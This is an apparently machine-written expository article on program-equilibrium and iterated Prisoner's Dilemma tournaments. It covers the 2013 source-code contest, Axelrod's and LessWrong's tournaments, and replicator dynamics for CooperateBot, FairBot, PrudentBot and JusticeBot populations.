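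HonoreDB noticed a feature of quines that may explain why the program never cooperated. The first copy a handwritten quine produces usually works the same way as the original but has slightly different text. Only the later copies are identical. A strict check for exact reproduction could therefore reject the programs it was meant to accept.

By the scoring formula, seven opponents cooperated with selbram's program in the official run. One participant checked them and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a DefectBot too. The exceptions were Margaret Sy's program, which cooperated by chance, and HonoreDB's. selbram's score is therefore a fair estimate of what a plain DefectBot would have earned. Several entries thus failed the easiest standard test, defecting against DefectBot. One entrant noticed before the deadline that his program cooperated with DefectBot and defected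 against itself, but submitted it anyway.

BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of its opponent's source code and defected if that length changed during simulation. BloodyShrimp meant to catch MimicBots that choose a random rank on their first move and then omit the code for choosing it from their later copies. The check caught few of those and mostly caught JusticeBot-like programs, which run their opponent against a short stand-in instead of against themselves. If the length did not change, the program behaved like a low-rank MimicBot.

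A program of that kind cooperates with CooperateBot, so another reader asked why BloodyShrimp had passed up 3 easy points. BloodyShrimp answered that trying to trick complicated programs sometimes meant failing to exploit simple ones. The plan worked fairly well. The program had the fourth-best average score, and its author reported that it never cooperated with a defector except when randomness was involved.

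nshepperd began with something close to PrudentBot. The first design cooperated only if the opponent would cooperate in return and would also defect against DefectBot. The second condition would have made it exploit CooperateBot. nshepperd removed it because it would have led every JusticeBot to defect, and concluded after the contest that this had probably been a bad idea, since three CooperateBots had entered.

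Restoring the condition would have gained nshepperd's program 1 point from each CooperateBot and lost it 1 point for each JusticeBot with which it would otherwise have reached mutual cooperation. If there were two or three JusticeBots, as Quinn's results suggest, the net gain would have been one point or none. The program lost more from a programming error, which made it crash whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's ordinary command for running code. Most of the opponents worth simulating used that command. The program averaged 26.55, barely more than a CooperateBot.

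The most ambitious entries thus did worse than their designs deserved. So8res, who had proposed MimicBots of fixed rank, entered a long program that averaged 32.93. One reader of its code thought much of it dealt with special cases that never came up. HonoreDB had planned a program that did more, but cut it down in a hurry when parts of it failed to run in the organiser's version of Scheme.

### The announced JusticeBot

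Before the deadline, one contestant announced a JusticeBot. Someone replied that such a program would be easy to recognise in a contest between programs that look for proofs, because an opponent could try to prove that the program's move always matched the opponent's own move against CooperateBot.

The reader who claimed that he had really submitted the reverse added "Well played." The reader may have been joking about bluffing, or may have seen the source code after the contest.

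If the claim was true, the bluff was clever. An author who believed the announcement would have cooperated with CooperateBot and given up a point against each of the three CooperateBots entered. The reversed program would then have defected against that author's entry for cooperating with CooperateBot, while cooperating with the entry of anyone who ignored the threat and exploited CooperateBot.

The announcer's forum name does not match any name in the published results, so it does not identify his entry. Entry B, by Watson Ladd, is an obvious candidate because two participants described it as a program of this type. Quinn named it as a target for a program that was nice to CooperateBot. Another participant wrote that it would have defected against his own unfinished program, which would have defected against CooperateBot. Both remarks fit an ordinary JusticeBot but not the reverse.

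Quinn's lead over selbram is also weak evidence against a reversed JusticeBot. It would have cooperated with selbram's program and defected against Quinn's, so explaining the gap would require an even larger number of ordinary testers. Entry B's official score of 27 fits either version. A JusticeBot could have reached it with about seven defections and ten cooperating opponents, and a reversed one with about 13 defections and seven cooperating opponents.

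So B was probably a JusticeBot. It is unclear from the discussion whether B was the announced program, or whether the announcement was honest. The organiser released the source code of all 21 entries, which is the only real evidence of what each program did.

The threat of punishment had some effect, whether or not this announcement was honest. Quinn and nshepperd chose to cooperate with CooperateBot because they expected JusticeBots, though only Quinn also took advantage of the JusticeBots.

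### Why three people entered CooperateBot

Quinn's first complaint described the authors of the CooperateBots as trolls, a word Quinn later withdrew. The complaint drew explanations from two of them.

One entrant read the discussion before the contest and found that people wrote much more about securing mutual cooperation than about exploiting weak programs. He guessed that most entries would cooperate with a CooperateBot, while complicated entries might fail to cooperate with each other. After the results, he called this hypothesis incorrect but worth testing.

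He was closer to being right than he thought. In the official run, opponents cooperated with the three CooperateBots in 39 of 60 matches, or 65 per cent. The total score implies that the other 18 entries received cooperation in only about 44 per cent of their matches, or slightly more if several programs failed to answer. But he was wrong to think the extra cooperation would be enough, because a program that never defects needs a great deal of it to make up for the point it gives away in every match. The CooperateBots averaged about 26 points, and the whole field about 29.

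The other author had tested the idea in a Python simulation of the tournament, using strategies that people had described in the comments. CooperateBot did fairly well because so many of those strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot. It lost ground mainly to random players and defectors. He also wanted the real tournament to include a simple program as a baseline, and he didn't know Scheme well enough to rewrite his more complicated designs in time.

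Both authors predicted the field from what people had said in public, but a reader pointed out that someone who plans to exploit trusting programs has good reason not to announce it. People had also said little about the random players. Quinn misjudged the field in the other direction, expecting fewer CooperateBots than there were. Another reader argued that contestants should expect some people not to play to win, and Quinn agreed that the wrong guess was nobody else's fault.

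### Objections to the contest

Participants made most of the criticisms of the tournament. One commenter thought the people who had worked hardest had prepared for opponents as sophisticated as their own programs and paid too little attention to simple ones. He believed a program could have won easily by defecting against every opponent that did not examine its code and doing something hard to exploit against the rest. BloodyShrimp largely agreed, but thought participants had misjudged how many simple programs there would be rather than overlooked them entirely.

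The commenter's advice is sound for the seven entries that ignored their opponents. A program that defected against all of them would have scored up to 7 points more than one that cooperated with them all. But winning might not have been easy, because a JusticeBot would have punished that program for defecting against CooperateBot.

Some people blamed the programming. Scheme makes it easy for one program to parse another's source code, but many forum members did not know the language, and several said it had put them off entering. BloodyShrimp saw signs of inexperience in the layout of the code, though he thought nshepperd's was the only entry to suffer a serious failure. HonoreDB's account suggests there was at least one more. Errors like these make the scores a poor measure of the strategies the entrants intended. For example, nshepperd's 25 points are weak evidence of how well it works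 to cooperate with programs that cooperate in return.

Other critics wanted the organiser to include a standard CooperateBot and DefectBot and to announce this beforehand. This would have spared authors like Quinn some guesswork, since they had to decide how to treat CooperateBots without knowing whether there would be any. Another suggestion was to make each program play a copy of itself. That would have given FairBot-like programs and MimicBots 2 more points and DefectBots 1 more, a small change in a total of more than 30.

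A more basic objection was that a single prize for first place gives authors a reason to reduce other people's scores as well as raise their own. Quinn's delay was an attempt to lower others' scores, since it could take a point from an opponent but could never add one to Quinn's own total. Some readers proposed rewarding each author according to points earned, with something the organiser could hand out without limit.

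There were also proposals to make programs easier to understand. No general method can predict what any program will do from its source code, so an author who wants other programs to cooperate has to write code that they can analyse. One reader suggested letting authors attach statements about their programs' behaviour, with proofs that the organiser's software would check. A program could then rely on a statement such as "this program always cooperates with programs that meet the following condition" without analysing any code. This would have brought the contest much closer to the setting that Barasz and colleagues studied, in which FairBot and PrudentBot do well. In 2013 the organiser was disappointed with the results and had no plans for a second tournament unless someone found rules that made effective programs easier to write.

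A few different entries would also have changed the order of the leading programs. Each additional CooperateBot would have given selbram 3 points and Quinn 2, so a fourth would have erased Quinn's lead. Each additional JusticeBot would have extended that lead by 2 points. If the field had contained three more of the MimicBots that selbram was expecting, and BloodyShrimp's program had reached mutual cooperation with all of them, it would have gained 6 points while Quinn and selbram gained 3 each. BloodyShrimp would then have had the best average, 40.37 to Quinn's 40.08.

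## Repeated tournaments and the player that always cooperates

In the 2013 contest, each pair of programs met once and could read each other's code. In an older and much larger group of tournaments, each pair plays a hundred rounds or more, and each program sees only the other's past moves. Researchers who work on these tournaments usually call CooperateBot "always cooperate" and DefectBot "always defect".

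CooperateBots are harder to recognise in repeated tournaments. An opponent that has cooperated for fifty rounds may be a CooperateBot, or it may be a program that cooperates only until someone defects against it. The two make the same moves as long as nobody defects. A player has to defect and see how the opponent responds to tell which one it faces, and some opponents punish a defection severely.

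### What a test defection costs

Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose tournaments made the repeated game famous, used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the repeated game, R must also exceed the average of T and S, so that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, two players who cooperate in all 200 rounds of a match earn 600 points each.

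A player that defects against CooperateBot in the first round as a test earns 5 points instead of 3, and it can gain another 2 points in each later round in which it defects.

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its opponent's previous move, so it responds to the test defection with one defection of its own. If the player cooperates in that round, it earns 5 and then 0, which is 1 point less than the 6 it would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation. If the player also copies its opponent's last move, the two take turns defecting, and the player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

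Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. After a player tests it by defecting, the player can do no better than keep defecting. If n rounds remain after the test, the player earns 5 + n points from the test onward, instead of the 3(n + 1) it would have earned by cooperating, a loss of 2n − 2. Testing in the first round of a 200-round match therefore loses 396 points. The player gains 2 points if it waits until the last round, because no opponent can retaliate after that.

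Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program called prober that runs such a test. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. If the opponent cooperates in rounds two and three, prober defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it plays tit for tat.

Tester, which David Gladstein submitted to Axelrod's second tournament, is a gentler design. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of an open-source library of strategies for this game, Tester also defects in the first round. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Against an opponent that never defects, Axelrod-Python's version cooperates in the second and third rounds, then alternates between defecting and cooperating.

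The scores below come from following these rules for 200 rounds. Tit for two tats is a more lenient version of tit for tat that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row.

| Player | Against CooperateBot | Against tit for tat | Against grim trigger | Against tit for two tats | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Prober | 996 | 599 | 202 | 216 | 198 |
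| Tester | 800 | 599 | 202 | 800 | 199 |

Prober gains 396 points from each CooperateBot and loses 398 to each grim trigger, so it needs to meet more CooperateBots than grim triggers for a net gain. It also misclassifies tit for two tats as a CooperateBot, because that program doesn't retaliate against a single defection. Tester makes the same error but gains points from it, because it never defects twice in a row and so never triggers retaliation. Defecting less often also means that Tester gains only about half of what it could from a CooperateBot, and it needs two lenient opponents to offset its loss to each grim trigger.

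Prober loses a point against each tit for tat, which hardly matters in a long match. Whether it gains by testing therefore depends on roughly the same comparison as whether a program gains by exploiting CooperateBot in the one-shot game, with grim triggers in place of JusticeBots. A grim trigger punishes only defections against itself, but a player that doesn't know which opponent it faces has to risk defecting against a grim trigger to find a CooperateBot. Testing later in the match doesn't change the comparison much, because it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss together.

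As in the one-shot game, no program does best against every opponent. Mathieu and Delahaye point out that the best first move is to defect against DefectBot but to cooperate against grim trigger.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported on a round robin among programs written mostly by game theory experts. He received 14 entries and added a player that moved at random. Each program also played a copy of itself. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest entry, written by Anatol Rapoport.

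The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. Most of the new entrants were computer hobbyists, and all of them could study the first tournament's results before writing their programs (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, which won again.

Entrants to the first tournament knew how long each match would last. As Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, players then have no reason to cooperate in the last round, since there is no future to influence. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For the second tournament, Axelrod therefore drew five match lengths at random, kept them from the entrants and used them for every pair. The lengths averaged 151 rounds, but he listed only four of them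 (63, 77, 151 and 308). From these figures, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, infer that the fifth was 156.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when its opponent does, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand. Because it never defects first, it can never discover that an opponent is a CooperateBot. It also can't finish a match ahead of its opponent, since it never defects more often than its opponent does. It won both tournaments by reaching mutual cooperation with much of the field.

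Tester, which looked for weak opponents, finished 46th, but Axelrod could predict a program's average score almost perfectly from its scores against Tester and four other opponents. In his formula, each extra point per round against Tester went with an extra 0.072 points per round overall. An extra point against one of 63 opponents directly adds only 0.016 to the average, so programs that did well against Tester also tended to do well against others.

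Tit for tat averages 3 points a round against Tester, while a CooperateBot averages 1.5. By Axelrod's formula, a program that let Tester exploit it like this would score about 0.11 lower overall than one that stopped it, if both did equally well against the other four opponents. The same gap separated first place from fourteenth in a later rerun.

### Rebuilding the second tournament

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives in a file that the University of Michigan last updated in 1996, but the program that ran the matches does not. Knight and colleagues made small changes so that a modern compiler would accept the entries, then connected them to Axelrod-Python to run the tournament. This avoided the errors that rewriting the strategies from descriptions could have introduced.

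In 25,000 reruns of the tournament, tit for tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round, and won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry averaged 2.861 and won 31 per cent. Axelrod had run the tournament only once, so with different random numbers he could well have announced Borufsen as the winner.

Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most of them by three places or fewer. Tester rose ten places, to 36th. Danny Champion's entry fell from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found that this entry did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches, and they fixed the error for their runs. They could not tell whether it had affected the result in 1980.

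Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative. This lets it identify and exploit the random player without a test defection. Against a player that cooperates half the time, tit for tat averages 2.25 points a round and a defector averages 3. Defecting against one such opponent in a field of 63 adds at most 0.012 to a program's average, which is less than the 0.017 by which Borufsen's program trailed.

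Exploiting a CooperateBot from the first round adds 2 points a round in one match, or 0.032 to a program's average score. One CooperateBot would therefore have been enough to put Borufsen's program ahead, if the program could have recognised it without losing points. Defecting once against every opponent as a test would lower the average by about 0.007 if they all forgave it as tit for tat does, and by about 0.03 more for each opponent that never forgave.

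Knight and colleagues asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. They added one, two, three or four strategies from the 209 others in the library, in every possible combination, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won about 85 per cent of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. In *A new preprint*, Knight warns against taking this as proof that tit for tat is strong. He thinks the original field happened to suit it, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake". Many entrants to the second tournament had read about the first and designed programs to cooperate well with tit for tat. On average, programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds.

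Results from a larger and more varied field support Knight's view. When all 272 strategies played each other, the winner averaged 2.802 points a round. The best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th with 2.735, ahead of tit for tat. Most of the top 15 were trained by computer. Knight and colleagues say that these new winners "appear to exploit weaker strategies", which raises the question of whether they exploit CooperateBot.

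### How the trained strategies treat a CooperateBot

The 2017 paper that introduced these strategies suggests it is not. The winner in the field of 272, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, chooses its moves from a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. The training procedure tried many such tables against a large collection of opponents, kept those with the highest total scores and varied them. Others in the top 15 are small neural networks or machines with a fixed number of internal states, produced in a similar way.

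According to *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the top performers never defect first, but they exploit weaker strategies that try to defect. They therefore always cooperate with CooperateBot, earning 3 points per round when they could earn 5 by defecting. Their tables may well contain instructions for exploiting an opponent that doesn't retaliate, but they never use them against CooperateBot because neither player defects first.

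The simplest of these strategies shows this most clearly. PSO Gambler Mem1 remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| It cooperated, the opponent defected | 0.52 |
| It defected, the opponent cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0.12 |

Against a CooperateBot, only the first row applies. But the third row means that once this strategy has defected against a cooperator, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. Suppose an opponent differs from a CooperateBot only in defecting in the first round. With probability 0.52, the strategy cooperates in the second round, and both players then cooperate until the end. With probability 0.48, it defects in the second round and exploits the opponent for the rest of the match.

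Mistakes have the same effect in tournaments that include noise, a small chance that a move comes out as its opposite. If noise flips 5 per cent of both players' moves, PSO Gambler Mem1 would cooperate with a CooperateBot in only about 44 per cent of rounds, because an accidental defection acts as a test the strategy would never choose to make. Noise also changes which strategies win. When Knight and colleagues added 1 per cent noise to Axelrod's original field, the winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, slightly below the average of 65 per cent. Tit for tat, which cooperated in 70 per cent, finished behind Borufsen's program in tenth place.

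The training procedure rewarded only total score, so it would have produced strategies that test their opponents if testing had raised that score. The make-up of the field is probably why it did not. In the 2017 tournament, each of the 176 strategies had 175 opponents. Exploiting one CooperateBot would have added 0.011 to a strategy's average score, and provoking one grim trigger would have lowered it by about as much. When the training procedure searched for the best deterministic strategy with a memory of one round, it found a grim trigger, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise, so it never cooperates again after a defection.

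Strategies that took advantage of others won many matches but scored poorly overall. DefectBot outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, and Naive Prober, which plays tit for tat but sometimes defects at random, won about 136. Neither was among the 15 highest scorers. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 had the highest average score, 2.955, but won only about 48 matches. Tit for tat won no matches, and it didn't win any of the 50,000 repetitions of the tournament.

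This result reverses when enough of the players can be exploited. Mathieu and Delahaye ran a round robin among all 32 programs that consist of a first move and a fixed reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. Four of these behave exactly like CooperateBot. Against DefectBot, 12 of the 32, including those four, cooperate in every round or in every round after the first, and another eight cooperate every other round. DefectBot therefore averaged about 3 points a round, as much as it would earn from constant mutual cooperation, and won. It didn't have to test its opponents, because it always defects. But it lost its lead when the programs then multiplied according to their scores.

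### LessWrong's 2011 tournament

LessWrong members held a repeated tournament in 2011. It had 25 entries, 21 of them distinct, and the organiser added a random player. Each program played a 100-round match against each of the 21 others, with payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and 0. Everyone knew the length of the matches in advance.

Four people submitted DefectBot, but the rules admitted identical programs only once. Nobody submitted a CooperateBot, so programs could gain nothing by exploiting one and could only lose points by testing for one. Exploiting the other simple bots added little to a total score, which averaged about 7,197 points for the tit-for-tat variants. Always defecting against the random player earned about 100 points more than playing tit for tat against it, and recognising DefectBot before the first move would have saved 1 point.

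Testing early would also have lost a program many points. The winner, by a contestant called malthrin, played tit for tat but defected for the rest of the match against anyone who had defected in the first few rounds. Two other entries defected for the rest of the match after any defection. A program that tested everyone in the first round would have lost almost 300 points against each of these three.

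One contestant, FAWS, did include a test but delayed it. If the opponent had cooperated for 20 rounds, the program defected once at a random point in the next ten. If the opponent didn't retaliate, the program kept defecting until the opponent did. The delay avoided malthrin's early check but not the two grim entries, and the tournament had no CooperateBot to make the risk worthwhile. In a second stage, where programs multiplied according to their scores, FAWS's program had died out by generation 40.

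The program that made the most elaborate attempt to learn about its opponents, RackBlockShooter, did even worse, scoring below the random player. It estimated the probability that its opponent would cooperate and updated the estimate after every round. The organiser concluded that it had lost more points by experimenting than it gained from what it learned, although one reader thought it did badly because it ended up defecting against everything that resembled tit for tat.

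DefectBot scored 3,174 points, also below the random player. DefectBot and one similar program won every match except one, which they drew, apparently against each other, but they still finished at the bottom of the table.

Contestants found more to exploit in the final rounds. Tit for tat can't punish a defection in the last round any more than CooperateBot can, so defecting then gains 3 points. If the opponent will also defect in the last round, a player gains 3 points by starting one round earlier, and an opponent who expects that can gain by starting earlier still. The most successful programs began defecting in round 98 or 99. Every program in the top five was sometimes the first to defect.

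The second stage began with 90 copies of each program. DefectBot, RackBlockShooter and the random player had disappeared by generation 6, and malthrin's program was the most numerous after 100 generations. The organiser later ran a longer simulation that also included 11 strategies from readers of his blog. In that simulation, malthrin's program, which defected only in the last two rounds, was eventually overtaken by one that defected in the last three and won their matches by 397 to 390.

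### Testing by simulation in 2014

In 2014 LessWrong members held another repeated tournament, this time letting programs simulate their opponents before each move. A program could find out how an opponent would respond to a defection without actually defecting. The tournament used Axelrod's payoffs, matches again lasted 100 rounds, and low scorers dropped out after each round robin. Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

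DavidMonRoBot used simulation instead of a test defection. It simulated the rest of the match twice, once after cooperating in the current round and once after defecting. It defected if the opponent would not punish a defection, and otherwise played tit for tat. Against a CooperateBot, such a program could earn 500 points instead of 300, with no risk of provoking a grim trigger.

Simulation also lets a program punish defections before they happen. One contestant described a simple strategy that cooperates until either player defects. In round 98 it simulates the last two rounds, and if the opponent defects in either, it defects immediately. An opponent that would have gained 2 points by defecting in round 100 instead loses several points over the last three rounds. This removes most of the advantage that late defectors had in 2011, although several entries in 2014 still defected near the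 end.

DavidMonRoBot tied for first place with CheeseBot, which used several simulation-based rules. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these two tied with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, which also looked for opponents that did not punish defection. Each of the three found that the other two would punish defection, so they cooperated with each other. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting against its rivals just before the end. In those runs it beat CheeseBot by 298 points to 293, giving up 2 points compared with full cooperation to lower CheeseBot's score by 7.

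Before the contest, one participant had suggested that a program could at least improve on tit for tat by defecting against CooperateBots, though he added that JusticeBots might punish it for this. Some entrants also expected the organiser's sample programs to play, but they did not, and again nobody entered a CooperateBot. The only unconditional player was a DefectBot, which cannot be exploited. DavidMonRoBot's author counted just three opponents that didn't simulate: DefectBot, a program that resembled tit for tat with some random moves, and one that played tit for tat but punished programs that tried to exploit it by simulation. Against the last of these, his program cooperated until the final round and then defected, which gained it 2 points. He concluded that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

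## Evolving populations: which strategies survive when winners multiply

In an evolutionary model, strategies that score well become more common and the others become rarer, so the scores change which opponents every program meets later. In an ordinary tournament, the field stays the same whatever the scores. The second stage of LessWrong's 2011 tournament used an evolutionary model. Biologists use such models to study inherited behaviour, and economists use them to study people who copy whoever is doing well.

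CooperateBots matter more here than in a tournament, because they can turn a population that resists DefectBots into one that feeds them.

### Replicator dynamics

The standard model is an equation called the replicator dynamics. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ that strategy's average payoff against a randomly chosen member of the population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

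dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. The ratio of one strategy to another grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. If FairBots score 2 and DefectBots score 1.5, for example, the ratio of FairBots to DefectBots doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

The equation leaves out chance, as if the population were infinitely large, and a strategy absent at the start can never appear. Both limits matter for CooperateBots. Models of finite populations include chance and new strategies, usually by letting one player at a time copy another, with an occasional random change of strategy called a mutation.

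### How CooperateBots spread among FairBots

Suppose a population consists of FairBots and a share c of CooperateBots. Everyone cooperates and scores 2, so the replicator dynamics leave c unchanged. In a finite population, however, c drifts at random. If there is a single CooperateBot among 99 FairBots, its descendants have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over, and about a 1 in 50 chance of reaching a majority before dying out. Those odds are small, but selection doesn't work against CooperateBots, and over a long enough time mutation produces many of them.

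A DefectBot that enters this population earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, for an average of 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c. It outscores the others when c is greater than one half.

The invasion is less bleak than the word suggests. Let C, F and D be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots. The ratio rule implies that (C + D)/F − ln(C/F) stays constant, so we can use it to trace the invasion from start to finish. In the table, DefectBots start out very rare and FairBots make up the rest.

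| CooperateBots at the start | DefectBots at their peak | CooperateBots left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 38% |
| 80% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.1% |

In every row the DefectBots die out again. They gain by exploiting CooperateBots, and as those disappear, FairBots that cooperate with each other outscore them. The FairBots' share never falls, because their score exceeds the population's average by F × D. DefectBots can take over the whole population only if chance eliminates the last FairBots, which is a real risk in a small population that has drifted to 90 per cent CooperateBots. Even then, FairBots can return, because one FairBot among DefectBots scores 1, the same as they do, and two FairBots score slightly more.

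PrudentBots change the population much earlier. A PrudentBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 2 from each FairBot, or 2 + c on average, where c is the CooperateBots' share of the population, so it gains on the FairBots whenever there are any CooperateBots. When PrudentBots have a share p, CooperateBots score 2 − 2p while FairBots still score 2, so the CooperateBots decline. PrudentBots also outscore DefectBots in any mixture that includes a FairBot or another PrudentBot to cooperate with.

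PrudentBots don't replace the FairBots, though. The ratio of PrudentBots to FairBots plus half the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots stays constant. So if PrudentBots start out very rare, their final ratio to FairBots is half the initial ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots. For example, a population of 60 per cent FairBots and 40 per cent CooperateBots, with very few PrudentBots, ends up as 75 per cent FairBots and 25 per cent PrudentBots. The two then earn the same, so their shares drift at random. If chance later removes the PrudentBots, CooperateBots can begin to spread again.

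Exploiting CooperateBot has a defence in an evolving population that it lacks in a single game. PrudentBots exploit CooperateBots only to gain an extra point for themselves, but this harms the CooperateBots and keeps them rare, which also keeps DefectBots out.

### What punishment costs in a population

With JusticeBots added at a share j, the average scores are as follows.

| Program | Average score |
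|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 + c − j |
| JusticeBot | 2 − p |
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2p |

When there are no PrudentBots, JusticeBots score the same as FairBots, so selection favors neither. Once PrudentBots are present, JusticeBots score p less than FairBots, because FairBots cooperate with PrudentBots and JusticeBots don't. JusticeBots' defection restrains PrudentBots, which outscore FairBots only while c exceeds j, but PrudentBots also reduce the number of JusticeBots relative to FairBots.

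The outcome depends on the starting mixture. CooperateBots decline relative to FairBots twice as fast as JusticeBots do, so the CooperateBots that PrudentBots exploit run out faster than the JusticeBots that punish PrudentBots. Each population in the table starts with 50 per cent FairBots and a few PrudentBots.

| CooperateBots | JusticeBots | PrudentBots | Final population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | die out at once | almost unchanged |
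| 30% | 20% | grow, then die out | 83% FairBots, 11% JusticeBots, 6% CooperateBots |
| 40% | 10% | grow and survive | 83% FairBots, 17% PrudentBots |

To grow at all, rare PrudentBots need more CooperateBots than JusticeBots, which is the tournament condition again. To survive, they need more than twice as many. In the middle row the JusticeBots succeed in driving the PrudentBots out, but their own share almost halves, most of the CooperateBots disappear anyway, and the FairBots gain the difference. Economists call a player in the FairBots' position a second-order free rider, because it contributes nothing to the punishment from which others benefit. (FairBots don't even benefit here, since PrudentBots never harmed them.)

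JusticeBots are also vulnerable to selective cooperators, which cooperate only with CooperateBot. In a population of CooperateBots, JusticeBots and FairBots, a rare selective cooperator outscores everyone else whenever JusticeBots outnumber FairBots. In an all-JusticeBot population, it earns 3 against each JusticeBot, while JusticeBots earn 2 against each other. It therefore takes over, and then earns 1 against its own copies. JusticeBots need FairBots in the population to be safe, but they lose population share to those FairBots whenever a PrudentBot appears.

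### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Biologists found the drift towards CooperateBot in repeated games long before anyone showed it for programs. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a finite population of players who always defect, always cooperate or play tit for tat. The population cycled as tit for tat replaced the defectors, unconditional cooperators spread among the tit-for-tat players, and defectors then replaced the cooperators.

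The population could spend nearly all of its time playing tit for tat, even though always defecting was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it. Theories of infinitely large populations would predict that the population settles on always defecting. How much cooperation a cycle produces depends on how long each stage lasts, and we can infer little about those lengths from the fact that defectors can always invade eventually.

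Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, found that this result does not hold in very long matches where players occasionally make the wrong move. Two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other's errors, so over an endless match they average only (T + R + P + S)/4, or 1.5 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An unconditional cooperator earns almost 2 against tit for tat, so it no longer needs luck to spread. The chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of tit-for-tat players stays above some fixed level however large the population is, and so does the chance that a defector then takes over from the cooperators. But the chance that another strategy takes over from the defectors shrinks exponentially with population size. With these three strategies, a large population therefore spends almost all its time defecting.

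Replacing tit for tat with win-stay lose-shift can reverse this. A player using this strategy repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Two such players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, a win-stay lose-shift player that defects by mistake earns T, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't drift into the population.

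Win-stay lose-shift is the closest strategy in repeated games to PrudentBot, because both exploit unconditional cooperators and so protect the population from the defectors that would follow them. But win-stay lose-shift switches after every bad result, so it cooperates with a defector every second round, whereas PrudentBot reads the defector's code and never cooperates with it. In the game Imhof and colleagues study, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. If unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift are all available, a large population settles on win-stay lose-shift when b is more than twice c, and on defection when it is less. Tit for tat never wins, but without it b must be more than three times c for win-stay lose-shift to win, because tit for tat breaks up populations of defectors and allows win-stay lose-shift to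 take over.

The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to a benefit of exactly twice the cost, so they lie on the boundary. In a calculation for 10,000 players at that ratio, the population spent 92 per cent of its time on always defecting and 6 per cent on win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that exploits cooperators but can sustain cooperation. Raising the ratio to 2.5 increased the share of win-stay lose-shift to 96.5 per cent.

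Results like these also depend on which mutations occur. Most models assume that any strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) found that plausible alternatives to this assumption led to less cooperation, both in repeated games and in models of costly punishment. The assumption is especially doubtful for programs. Deleting FairBot's proof search leaves a program that always makes the same move, and half the time that program would be a CooperateBot, but turning FairBot into PrudentBot requires adding a second search in a stronger proof system. If new programs come mainly from small changes to code, CooperateBots should appear more often than the PrudentBots that would keep them rare.

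According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, every equilibrium of the repeated game is vulnerable to some sequence of mutants, given a wide enough choice of mutants. The first mutants in the sequence can spread by chance, as CooperateBots do among FairBots, and later mutants can then benefit from their presence.

### Populations of programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics to programs in the one-shot game with visible source code. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection was worth nothing and a program that cooperated with a defector lost a point. Their main population contained eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot (a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs) and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects.

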